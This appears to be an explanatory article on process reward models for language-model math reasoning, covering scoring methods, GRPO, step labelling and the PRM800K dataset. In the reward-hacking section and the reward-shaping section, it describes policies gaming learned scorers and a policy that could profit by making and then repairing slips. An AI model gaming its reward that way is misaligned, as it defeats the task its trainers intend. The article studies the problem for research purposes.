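# Process reward models and per-step supervision for reasoning

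## What per-step rewards are for

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a language model's written reasoning. Researchers use the scores to choose the best of several solutions and to train the language model to write better ones. The older and simpler practice is to score only the finished solution, usually by checking its final answer. Both practices developed around mathematics problems, where solutions have visible steps and a short program can check the answer.

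### How a language model writes a solution

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the problem and the text so far, and one is then drawn at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same problem can therefore give different solutions. Writing out its working also helps a model reach the right answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a 6-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic problems. It solved 20.6% of test problems when it wrote out its working and 5.2% when it had to answer immediately.

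The policy is the language model that writes the solutions, and a step is one unit of a solution, in mathematics usually a line. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained a version of GPT-4 to start a new line for each step, so that a program could find the steps by their line breaks. One of their problems concerns a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The task is to find the numerator. Suppose the policy writes this:

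1. Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7.
2. Then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
3. Cross-multiplying, 5x = 2(3x − 7).
4. Expanding the bracket, 5x = 6x − 7.
5. So x = 7.

The correct answer is 14. The first three lines are correct. The fourth line doubles the 3x but not the 7, giving 6x − 7 instead of 6x − 14. The fifth line follows correctly from the fourth, but it is wrong because it carries over that error.

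### Outcome and process reward models

A reward model takes a problem and a solution and returns a score for how good the solution is. Developers usually make one by adding a small output layer to a language model and training it on labelled examples. For chat assistants, the labels mostly record which of two responses a person preferred. Labelling takes less work in mathematics, because an answer key (the known correct final answers to a set of problems) is enough to mark any solution right or wrong.

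An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole solution, namely the estimated probability that it is correct. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs on solutions sampled from the policy, which a program had marked against the answer key. During training the model makes a prediction at every token, and all the predictions for one solution share the same target. At test time only the prediction at the last token counts. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, writes the loss, the quantity that training drives down, as

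$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(r\log p_t + (1-r)\log(1-p_t)\big)\right]$$

where T is the number of tokens in the solution, r is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, p_t is the probability of correctness that the model predicts at token t, and the expectation averages over the training set. This is the cross-entropy loss. When r is 1, only the term −log p_t survives, so a prediction of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Confident mistakes are expensive.

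A process reward model makes one prediction at the end of each step, and each step has its own target, the step label. For a solution with K steps,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big(y_i\log q_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-q_i)\big)\right]$$

where y_i is 1 if step i is correct and 0 if it is not, and q_i is the predicted probability that step i is correct, given the problem and the steps before it. Ranking whole solutions still takes a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities together, which gives the model's estimate that every step is correct. If a PRM gave the five lines above the scores 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.05 and 0.40 (invented figures), the solution would score about 0.02.

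The two losses apply the same function, and the choice of function seems to matter little. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists squared error as a standard alternative for step scores. Cobbe and colleagues used squared error for their outcome-trained scorer and found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference. The two kinds of model differ in their labels. An answer key provides every outcome label r without further annotation, but none of the step labels y_i.

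### Choosing among many solutions

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, which improves answers without changing the policy. The policy writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. Cobbe and colleagues built an early and influential version. They trained a policy on worked solutions for only two passes through the data, because its solutions grew less varied after that. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labeled each correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the label. They called this second model a verifier, though later work would call it an ORM.

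On test problems, Cobbe and colleagues again sampled 100 solutions and returned the top-ranked one. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter policy and a scorer of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, a gain equal to roughly a thirtyfold increase in model size. With little training data, the scorer gave no benefit. Accuracy rose with the number of samples up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell. They suggest this is because a wide enough search turns up wrong solutions that the scorer rates highly.

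Majority voting needs no reward model. The policy writes many solutions, a program extracts the final answer from each, and the most frequent answer wins. For N sampled solutions with final answers a_1 to a_N, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the rule as

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_k = a)$$

where the indicator is 1 when solution k ends in answer a and 0 otherwise. The idea is that many valid routes lead to the same right answer, while mistakes scatter. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method under the name self-consistency and tested it with 40 samples per problem. It beat a single answer, made by always taking the likeliest next token, on arithmetic problems for all four language models in the study. Voting fails when the mistakes do not scatter. If forgetting to double the 7 is the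 policy's most common way through the fraction problem, then 7 wins the vote however many solutions it writes. A scorer can in principle rescue a correct answer that only a few solutions reach, so majority voting is the natural baseline for any reward model to beat. The two also combine: with 100 samples, Cobbe and colleagues did best by letting the three to five top-ranked solutions vote.

Two problem sets recur throughout this research. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released, has 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps each. MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), has 12,500 high-school competition problems whose final answers a program can match exactly. Both are now too easy to separate leading models. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) listed GPT-4 at 92.0% on GSM8K and 52.9% on MATH, which still left plenty of room for improvement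 on MATH. The *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which rates benchmarks by how informative they still are, classed GSM8K as saturated. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and noted that no score on it is reported for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. Gains on these sets mostly show how much step scores helped policies much weaker than today's.

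### Credit assignment

Credit assignment means working out which parts of a solution caused its success or failure, which is difficult with only an outcome label. The five-line solution to the fraction problem gives 7 instead of 14, so its outcome label is 0. That label is the target for every token, including those in the three correct lines. Process labels would be 1 for each of the first three lines and 0 for the fourth, showing where the error occurred.

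An ORM can still learn something about where solutions go wrong, but only by comparing many of them. With enough samples, it can learn that the line 5x = 6x − 7 appears almost only in wrong solutions, while 5x = 2(3x − 7) appears in both right and wrong ones. Cobbe and colleagues found some sign of this. A scorer that made a prediction at every token learned more slowly than one that made a single prediction at the end, but it ended up performing better and was less prone to overfitting. In one hand-picked example, it gave a low score to a solution with faulty reasoning and a correct answer, even though training would have labelled such a solution "correct". But they got much better results from a large policy with a small scorer than from the reverse, and took this as a hint that the scorer often relied on coarse cues and did not check the solution thoroughly.

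Lightman and colleagues point out that most of the solutions a policy writes to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so labeling another one "wrong" adds little information. Step labels on the same solution show how many of the opening steps were correct and where the first error is. They believe this explains their PRM's strong performance. This is plausible, but their experiments compare kinds of supervision and do not isolate credit assignment as the cause.

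Outcome labels also mark some flawed solutions as correct. A solution might reach 5x = 6x − 14, wrongly conclude that x = −14, then drop the minus sign for no stated reason and give the right answer, 14. It gets the same label as a flawless solution. Such false positives put bad reasoning into the training data as if it were correct.

### From rewards to training

Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged and generates N solutions for every problem, whereas reinforcement learning changes the policy. The policy writes solutions, a reward model or a checking program scores them, and an update adjusts the policy's parameters. In policy-gradient methods, the family most used for language models, the update for each token is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that token more likely, multiplied by a number for how well things went. A positive number makes the token more likely in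 future and a negative number makes it less likely. The larger the number's magnitude, the larger the change.

The raw reward is a poor choice for that number. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, wrong solutions produce no update, and success on a trivial problem counts as much as success on a hard one. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, which makes the updates less noisy without changing their direction on average. The result, called the advantage, measures how much better a response or step did than the baseline.

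One established method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. Each token then has its own baseline and its own advantage, which is a form of credit assignment. But the second network is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train well when the only reward arrives at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* did away with it. Its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline:

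$$A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of response i, and t is a token's position in that response. The right-hand side does not depend on t, so every token in a response receives the same advantage.

Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to the fraction problem and two of them reach 14. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The five-line solution is among the wrong ones, so the update applies the same negative advantage to its first three lines as to its fourth. The two correct solutions probably contain the same opening lines and partly offset this by pushing them up, but the correction relies on averaging over many samples. If all eight solutions fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage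 is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem, however far the solutions got before going wrong.

Dividing by the standard deviation is optional. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues against it because it gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always or almost never solved. The division roughly triples each advantage when one response in eight succeeds, but only doubles it when four do. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO, keeps the subtraction and drops the division. Lambert sees a drawback in this, because a hard question that only one response in a group solves may deserve the extra weight. With or without the division, the advantage is the same throughout a response. Scoring individual steps would let it vary, and *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO that uses such scores.

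### Reward hacking and the source of a step score

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better. It can happen whenever the reward is an imperfect measure of the task, and Lambert calls the reward signal in training from human feedback "at best a proxy objective". Cobbe and colleagues saw a mild case of the same weakness when accuracy fell beyond 400 samples. They had not trained the policy against the scorer, but a large set of random samples still contained wrong solutions with high scores. Training against the scorer makes the problem worse because each update makes high-scoring text more likely, regardless of why it scored well.

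In reinforcement learning, a verifier now usually means a procedure that its users treat as a reliable judge of success, such as answer matching, unit tests for code or a proof checker. It is much harder to fool than a learned reward model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* uses a simple rule that gives a reward of 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A learned reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so developers commonly penalise a policy for drifting far from where it started. The paper argues that this penalty can be dropped when the reward comes from a rule.

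No comparable rule exists for the lines of an ordinary written solution. An answer key has one entry per problem, but many valid solutions can reach that answer, and a line can be true without helping to solve the problem. Lightman and colleagues saw no simple way to automate the labelling, so they paid people to do it, which produced the 800,000 step labels in the PRM800K dataset. Math-Shepherd, a method from the same year, has a model finish each partial solution several times and counts how often it reaches the known answer. For tasks with no answer key, developers have turned to rubrics, which are weighted lists of written requirements that a language model checks one by one. All of these give a more detailed signal than a final answer does, but if that signal is often wrong or easy to fool, it could train a worse policy than a crude signal that is nearly always right.

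## Deciding what a step is and what its label means

Collecting step labels requires first deciding where each step ends and what a step must do to earn a label of 1. In the fraction problem, the steps are easy to separate because the policy wrote one equation per line, and the first bad line is plainly wrong. The fifth line, "So x = 7", is harder to label. It follows from the line above it but is false, so its label depends on whether "correct" means that a step follows from the previous one or that it is true.

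### Where one step ends

Most developers split the text into steps with a simple rule. *PDCR* (2026), a paper on rewards for models that reason about images, describes such rules as common, lightweight and usable with any model. Lightman and colleagues split solutions at single line breaks, while *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) splits them at double line breaks. *PACR* (2025) starts a new step at a line break or at a full stop followed by a space. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides the text into steps with roughly the same number of tokens, then moves each cut to the next line break.

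The length of a step affects what its label can show. If the third and fourth lines of the fraction solution formed one step, it would contain a correct equation and a wrong one, and a single label of 0 would not show which was wrong. Dividing a solution into very short steps creates more steps to label, many of which contain nothing to judge.

Line breaks are also unlikely places to find a decision. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, found that a policy's confidence, the probability it gave to the token it wrote, is particularly high at line breaks. Confidence tends to drop inside mathematical expressions, at the choice of a noun and at the final answer. They therefore cut solutions at the least confident 2% of tokens, a figure they took from a claim about how much of human thinking is deep thinking. The resulting PRM was the best selector in three of four best-of-N comparisons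 on GSM8K and MATH-500, and its training data cost less than 70% as much to build as that of two earlier open PRMs. This is weak evidence that the cuts helped, since the earlier PRMs also differed in their training data.

Other developers let a language model choose the boundaries. *StepWiser* (2025) trains the policy to divide its own reasoning into coherent chunks and reports that this does not reduce the policy's performance. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had a language model re-divide about 2,000 long solutions, then trained a policy on the result. They found that splitting at double line breaks separated connected thoughts and produced many pieces to annotate.

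For an agent, a model that acts in an environment and reads what comes back, the turn is a more natural unit. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists one PRM for agents, AgentPRM, trained on data from shopping, navigation and crafting tasks. Treating each turn as a step settles where steps begin and end but not what their labels mean, because a search that finds nothing may still have been a sensible action.

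### Correctness, value and progress

A step label can record any of three things. Correctness is whether the step is valid, given the problem and the steps before it. Value is how likely the policy is to reach the right answer from this point. Progress is how much the step changed that likelihood. For a problem x and steps a_1 to a_t, value and progress are

$$Q^{\pi}_t = \Pr(\text{correct final answer} \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_t), \qquad A^{\pi}_t = Q^{\pi}_t - Q^{\pi}_{t-1}$$

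where the policy π writes the rest of the solution and Q_0 is its success rate from the problem alone. Progress is an advantage for a single step, with the success rate just before the step as the baseline. Developers usually estimate Q as Math-Shepherd does, from sampled completions of the partial solution.

Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time. In one solution, it restates the problem, finds the key idea, makes a mistake and then corrects it. Its success rates after these four steps are 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9.

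| Step | Correctness | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Key idea | 1 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Slip | 0 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Repair | 1, 0 or no label, by convention | 0.9 | +0.3 |

The restatement and the key idea get the same correctness label. Progress separates them, but it doesn't show whether a step is valid, because a false step that happened to point the policy in a useful direction would get a positive label. The slip is wrong, but its value of 0.6 is higher than that of the correct restatement because it follows the key idea and the policy often corrects its mistakes.

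That last effect is noise for anyone who wants correctness labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) removes some of this noise by having a language model read each successful completion. A completion that explicitly corrects the step being tested counts as a failure for that step. If every success after the slip came from such a correction, the slip's score would fall from 0.6 to 0, matching its correctness label.

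A step's value also depends on which model finishes the solution, while its validity does not. When Yang and colleagues had two different models complete the same 1,000 solutions, the resulting labels agreed on only 79% of steps. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues therefore reserve the name PRM for models that judge the current step and call models that forecast success value models, though much of the literature uses "PRM" for both. Liu, Xu and colleagues describe two systems, BiRM and DuaShepherd, that predict both a step's correctness and its value, with separate outputs.

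### Stopping at the first error

The table leaves the repair's correctness open because many datasets have no label for it. Lightman and colleagues supervised each solution only up to its first incorrect step, partly to make the comparison with outcome labels cleaner. Both kinds of label then give the same information about a correct solution, and for a wrong one the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. They also wanted to limit the labeling work. Without an answer key, a person can establish that a solution is wrong only by finding a mistake in it, so labeling steps up to the first mistake takes little more work than labeling the outcome.

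Later papers add that the correctness of steps after an error, such as "So x = 7", is ambiguous, and they handle these steps differently. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues delete them to avoid confusing the model in training. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) marks them all negative. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels prefixes instead of steps, where a prefix is the problem plus the first few steps, and counts a prefix as erroneous if it contains any logical error. Every prefix after the first erroneous one is then erroneous too, so the PRM only has to find the first. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a whole solution by one number, the position of its first error.

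This convention also reduces the work of automatic labelling. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a binary search that tests the middle of a wrong solution, discards the half that cannot contain the first error, and repeats. Finding the first error in a 16-step solution then takes four tests. But the search works only if every prefix that extends past the first error also tests as bad, which may not hold if the policy corrects its own mistakes.

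Reasoning models routinely write long solutions in which they try a route, doubt it, go back and start again. It can be unclear where one step ends and the next begins, since a sentence like "Wait, let me check that" makes no claim that could be right or wrong. Yang and colleagues tested three open PRMs on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the policy had made mistakes and corrected them. The best PRM accepted 98% of the first set and 88% of the second. For the other two, acceptance fell from 93% to 59% and from 79% to 27%. Part of the drop follows from how the task is defined, because a PRM trained to flag the first error should flag it even if the policy later corrects it. Such a PRM is still a poor tool for selecting solutions that end correctly.

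Yang and colleagues replaced the convention with two rules. A step that builds on an earlier error is wrong, and a step that corrects the error or starts a sound new approach is correct, so the repair gets a 1. They had a reasoning model apply the rules, collected 1.7 million training samples and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM. On their own step-level test, its F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms, was 0.83, against 0.77 for the best alternative. That test presumably follows the same two rules, which would favour their model. Using each PRM to choose among 64 solutions is a fairer comparison, and theirs reached 81.6% on MATH-500 against 77.8% for the runner-up.

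### The case for rewarding progress

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that step rewards should not target the correctness of a step, because a policy may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to an answer. They instead judge a step reward by whether it leads to more correct final answers.

They also object to value, using an example from beam search, in which the policy builds several solutions in parallel. In each round, the policy proposes a few next steps for each partial solution, a PRM scores all the steps, and only the few with the highest scores are kept. In the example, one step lowers its solution's chance of success by 0.05, while another raises its solution's chance by 0.20 from a lower starting point. Ranking by value keeps the first step and discards the second, because value combines the quality of the step with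 how promising the solution already was.

Their own score keeps value and adds progress to it:

$$Q^{\pi}_t + \alpha A^{\mu}_t$$

Here π is the policy to be improved, α is a weight, and μ is the prover, a second policy whose success rates define progress.

The proposal uses a separate prover because measuring progress under π itself can fail in both reinforcement learning and search. In reinforcement learning, it adds nothing new, because training on final answers already raises or lowers each step's probability, on average, in proportion to that progress. Adding it again only makes the same update larger. In search, a weak π has success rates near zero before and after almost every step, so the differences are near zero too. A very strong prover also fails, because it can reach the answer from almost anywhere, even after a useless step. When Setlur and colleagues trained policies on value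 under strong provers, the policies learned only to rephrase the question.

A convenient family of provers is best-of-K, which samples K completions from π and keeps the best. If the selection is perfect, its success rate is

$$Q^{\mu}_t = 1 - (1 - Q^{\pi}_t)^K$$

On a hard problem, a good step might raise π's success rate from 0.05 to 0.15, a gain of 0.10. With K = 4, the prover's rate rises from 0.19 to 0.48, so the step's progress is 0.29. With K = 128, both rates are almost 1 and the difference is about 0.001.

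Their theoretical analysis, which assumes exact success rates, gives two conditions for a useful prover. The prover's progress scores should differ clearly among the steps π might take, and they should not conflict too strongly with π's own progress scores. Neither condition requires the prover to be better than π at solving problems.

To apply the idea, they trained models to predict the prover's progress and called them process advantage verifiers (PAVs). A PAV is a PRM whose labels come from completions checked against known answers, so training one requires an answer key but no human step labels. The policies were Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH.

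Beam search with PAVs was more than 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM. The abstract reports that it was also 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient, but the results section reports ten times for the two smaller models and five for the largest. This comparison changes both the search procedure and the reward, so comparing PAVs with beam search on value scores alone is a better test of progress. PAVs were still eight times more compute-efficient in that comparison. Best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32, and the 27B policy did better with the 9B model as its prover than with itself.

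In reinforcement learning, adding PAV rewards raised test accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone for both the 2B and 9B policies, and the policies needed about a sixth as many training samples to reach a given accuracy. The trained policy also solved some problems that the original could not solve in 256 attempts. The 2B model was the best prover for both policies, which supports the claim that a weak prover can help a stronger policy. The accuracy gains are large compared with those in earlier work, which Setlur and colleagues put at 1 to 2%. However, they come from one family of fairly small models on one set of problems, and there is no automatic way to choose a good prover as the policy changes during training.

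### When step rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Extra rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen's (2016) seminar slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. A policy rewarded only for increases in its success rate could do something similar. In the worked example, it would earn 0.4 for the key idea and another 0.3 for repairing its own slip, so it would gain reward by making the slip. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* prevents this by giving credit only when the model's confidence in the correct answer exceeds its level after every earlier step. Applied to these success rates, that rule gives the repair no credit.

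Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a general solution, potential-based reward shaping. Choose any function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state, which in this setting means each partial solution. For a move from state s to state s′, add the reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. They proved that the best policies with the extra reward are exactly the best policies without it. They also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other change carries this guarantee without further assumptions about the task.

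The reason is easiest to see with γ = 1, where the end state must have zero potential, as Klassen notes. Adding up the extra rewards over a whole solution cancels the intermediate potentials and leaves −Φ(start). Every solution to the problem gets the same extra reward, so their ranking cannot change. This holds even if Φ is a poor guess, though a good one speeds up learning.

A bonus of 1 for each correct step fails this test, since ten true but pointless restatements would earn ten extra points. Rewarding progress is safe when only the total over the solution counts. A finished solution has a success rate of 1 or 0, so its progress adds up to the outcome minus the starting rate. If the worked solution ends correctly, the total is 0.5, with or without the slip. But the update in Setlur and colleagues' method credits each step with only its own progress, not that of later steps, so the terms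 do not cancel. If they did, the average update would again be the one from final answers alone. Because the theorem does not cover their update, the method relies on the prover not disagreeing too strongly with the policy.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build a PRM directly on shaping. Their model estimates h_t, the probability that step t is the one where the reasoning goes irrecoverably wrong, given that it was sound until then. The potential is the logarithm of the probability that the reasoning is still sound, and the reward for step t works out as

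$$r_t = \log(1 - h_t)$$

This reward is never positive, so neither padding a solution nor repairing a mistake earns any. The rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole solution is correct. That total varies between solutions, and the policy maximises only it when no answer key supplies a separate outcome reward. The theorem then does not protect against errors in the estimate.

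## Collecting step labels from people

The most direct way to label a step for correctness is to have a person read it. This is slow because the reader has to follow the mathematics instead of just comparing final answers. DeepMind tested what such labels add on grade-school problems and OpenAI tested it on competition problems, and their results appear to conflict.

### Similar answers, sounder reasoning

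*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared process and outcome supervision on GSM8K using two error rates. The final-answer error is the share of test problems that a system gets wrong. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the trace error is the share that contain a wrong step. Raters estimated the trace error by reading 200 such solutions per system. In one example with a wrong step, a man uses 6 face masks a day and the question is how many he uses every 2 days. The solution states that "there are 2 days in a day" and then gives the right answer, 12.

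All the policies came from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. One was trained to imitate GSM8K's worked solutions, which is a form of process supervision because every line is a target. Another started with only five worked solutions in its prompt and was then trained repeatedly on its own solutions that reached the right answer. Each policy generated 96 solutions per test problem, and the final answer was chosen by majority vote or by a vote weighted by a reward model's scores.

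| Policy trained on | Vote | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | Majority | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Majority | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Weighted by ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Final answers | Weighted by ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Weighted by PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers lowered final-answer accuracy by less than two points, and it needed only one to four tokens of supervision per problem, compared with hundreds for a worked solution. But many more of the correct answers came from faulty solutions. The trace figures are noisy because two raters often disagreed and the table gives their average. Counting only errors that both raters saw lowers the two majority-vote figures to 4.8% and 7.9%, while counting errors that either rater saw raises them to 18.0% and 31.7%. The policy trained on worked solutions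 has the lower error rate either way.

Only the last row of the table involves people judging a policy's individual steps. Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidate labellers on four solutions each and accepted the 21 who found the first major mistake in at least three. A major mistake was a step that stated something incorrect or that the policy would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Labellers saw a reference solution next to the policy's solution. At first they also had to write a corrected version of the bad step, but the researchers found this task hard to explain precisely and had no easy way to measure agreement on it. The researchers discarded the work of four labellers who agreed too rarely with the others, which left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

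The remaining labellers agreed 92% of the time on where the first mistake was. They agreed much less on whether a solution with a correct final answer contained any mistakes, which an answer key would miss. Cohen's kappa for that judgment was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Uesato and colleagues explain that mistakes are usually clear-cut when the final answer is wrong but can be subtle when it is right.

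The PRM's lead over the ORM in the table is too small to mean much. The comparison is also not clean, because the researchers had so few labelled solutions that they started the PRM from the trained ORM's parameters. The last row therefore shows what a modest number of step labels adds to an outcome-trained scorer. The ORM was already good at judging steps, and its predictions matched the human step labels on 85% of steps but the outcome labels it had trained on for only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to recognise a correct step more easily than to work out the final answer internally. They caution that this may be particular to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

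Training the policy with the reward models gave a similar result. The policy that had learned from worked solutions had a final-answer error of 12.7% and a trace error of 3.4% when an ORM selected the solutions for further training. When a PRM selected one step at a time, the figures were 12.9% and 3.8%. For the policy that had seen only five worked solutions, trace error was 12.4% when answer matching selected the solutions it trained on and 5.5% when an ORM did. So on grade-school problems, an ORM trained with an answer key provided most of the benefit of human step labels.

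### The making of PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger policy, about 80 times as many step labels, and harder problems from the MATH dataset. They fine-tuned the policy, GPT-4, to write one step per line, using a single pass over its own step-by-step solutions that reached the right answer. They never trained the policy on the reward models' scores, so the study only tests how well a reward model can choose among the policy's solutions.

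Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution. Everything else is negative. Under the written instructions, labellers had to reject a step if checking it would take pencil and paper, but could accept a sensible idea that later turned out to be a dead end. A positive label therefore reflects correctness, clarity and a person's sense of progress, and does not depend on how often the policy goes on to succeed. The neutral label let the researchers wait until test time to decide whether to count ambiguous steps as positive or negative.

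One problem in the released data is to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20), which is 40,000. The policy's first two lines restated the task and proposed factoring both numbers, and the labeller marked both lines neutral. In the third line, the policy wrote that 200,000 equals 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is actually 320,000. The labeller marked this line negative and did not label the other 13 lines, which carried the mistake through to a final answer of 320,000. The labeller spent a little under five minutes on the entry, including rating four alternative versions of the third line.

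In the first phase of collection, which produced about 5% of the data, labellers rated several candidate next steps at each point and could write their own if all the candidates were bad. The solution then continued from one of the good candidates. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made no progress. The researchers then switched to showing labellers complete solutions and ending the task at the first negative step.

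This second phase ran in ten rounds. In each round, the policy wrote many solutions per problem, the best PRM so far ranked them, and the labellers received the highest-ranked solutions that ended in a wrong answer, which the researchers called "convincing wrong-answer solutions". The researchers then retrained the PRM on all the labels collected so far. The PRM had rated each of these solutions highly despite a mistake, so labelling one was likely to improve the PRM more than labelling a solution with obvious errors. The policy reached the correct answer in only 13% of the second-phase solutions, yet labellers accepted 74% of the steps, because most wrong solutions begin with several good steps.

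Before the second phase, every labeller answered 30 screening questions for which the researchers had already decided the acceptable labels. Only those who chose acceptable labels at least 75% of the time could continue. Each round also included 10 to 20 check questions, which the researchers used to remove labellers whose work had worsened and to write guidance on common mistakes.

In total they collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. They dropped the quality-control labels and those from tasks that a labeller could not complete, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get that many problems without labelling the same ones too often, they moved 4,500 problems from MATH's test set into the training data. Later papers call the remaining 500 test problems MATH-500.

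The researchers used an answer key to filter the solutions that taught the policy its format and to find wrong-answer solutions to show to labellers. Labellers also saw the correct final answer to each problem, which helped them notice their own misunderstandings. They did not see a reference solution, because it might have biased them towards one route. People could still label steps in a field without known answers, but researchers could not guarantee that a chosen solution contained a mistake, and labellers would have less to check their reasoning against.

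### Results on MATH and on newer exams

The policy generated up to 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 test problems, and each method chose one. The PRM's choice was correct for 78.2% of problems, the ORM's for 72.4%, and majority voting's for 69.6%. The PRM led at every number of solutions, and its lead grew with more solutions. Weighting the vote by PRM scores gave no noticeable improvement. By 2025, Zhang and colleagues had reported 87.1% accuracy on MATH from a majority vote over eight solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model.

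The 5.8-point gap between the two reward models is hard to interpret because they were trained on different data. Lightman and colleagues trained the ORM on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, a set about ten times larger than PRM800K and with no overlap. They did not train it on PRM800K's solutions alone because so few of those end in a correct answer, and mixing them with random samples did not help. The PRM had both step labels and solutions chosen to be difficult for it, while the ORM's labels included false positives from grading only the final answer.

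Some test problems had probably appeared in GPT-4's training data, since people discuss MATH problems online. Lightman and colleagues expected this to affect all three methods about equally. As a further check, they tested the methods on questions from exams released after the training data was compiled. These were US Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which cover introductory university material, and the AMC high-school mathematics competitions. Each method chose among 100 solutions per question.

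| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams and beat it only on the AMC competition problems, which most resemble its training data. The PRM beat majority voting everywhere, so its scoring seems to have generalized better to unfamiliar questions. But it led by only two questions in physics and three in calculus, and about 17 of its overall lead of 27 questions came from the AMC. The exams also differ only slightly from MATH, since they consist of technical questions with definite answers.

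### A large PRM in place of the labellers

Separating the effect of step labels from the other differences would have required far more human labelling, so Lightman and colleagues used their finished PRM to label solutions for training much smaller models, with about 200 times less pretraining compute. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small policy and labelled the same solutions in three ways. They trained one reward model on the large PRM's labels for each step, one on its labels for whole solutions, and one on whether the final answer matched the key.

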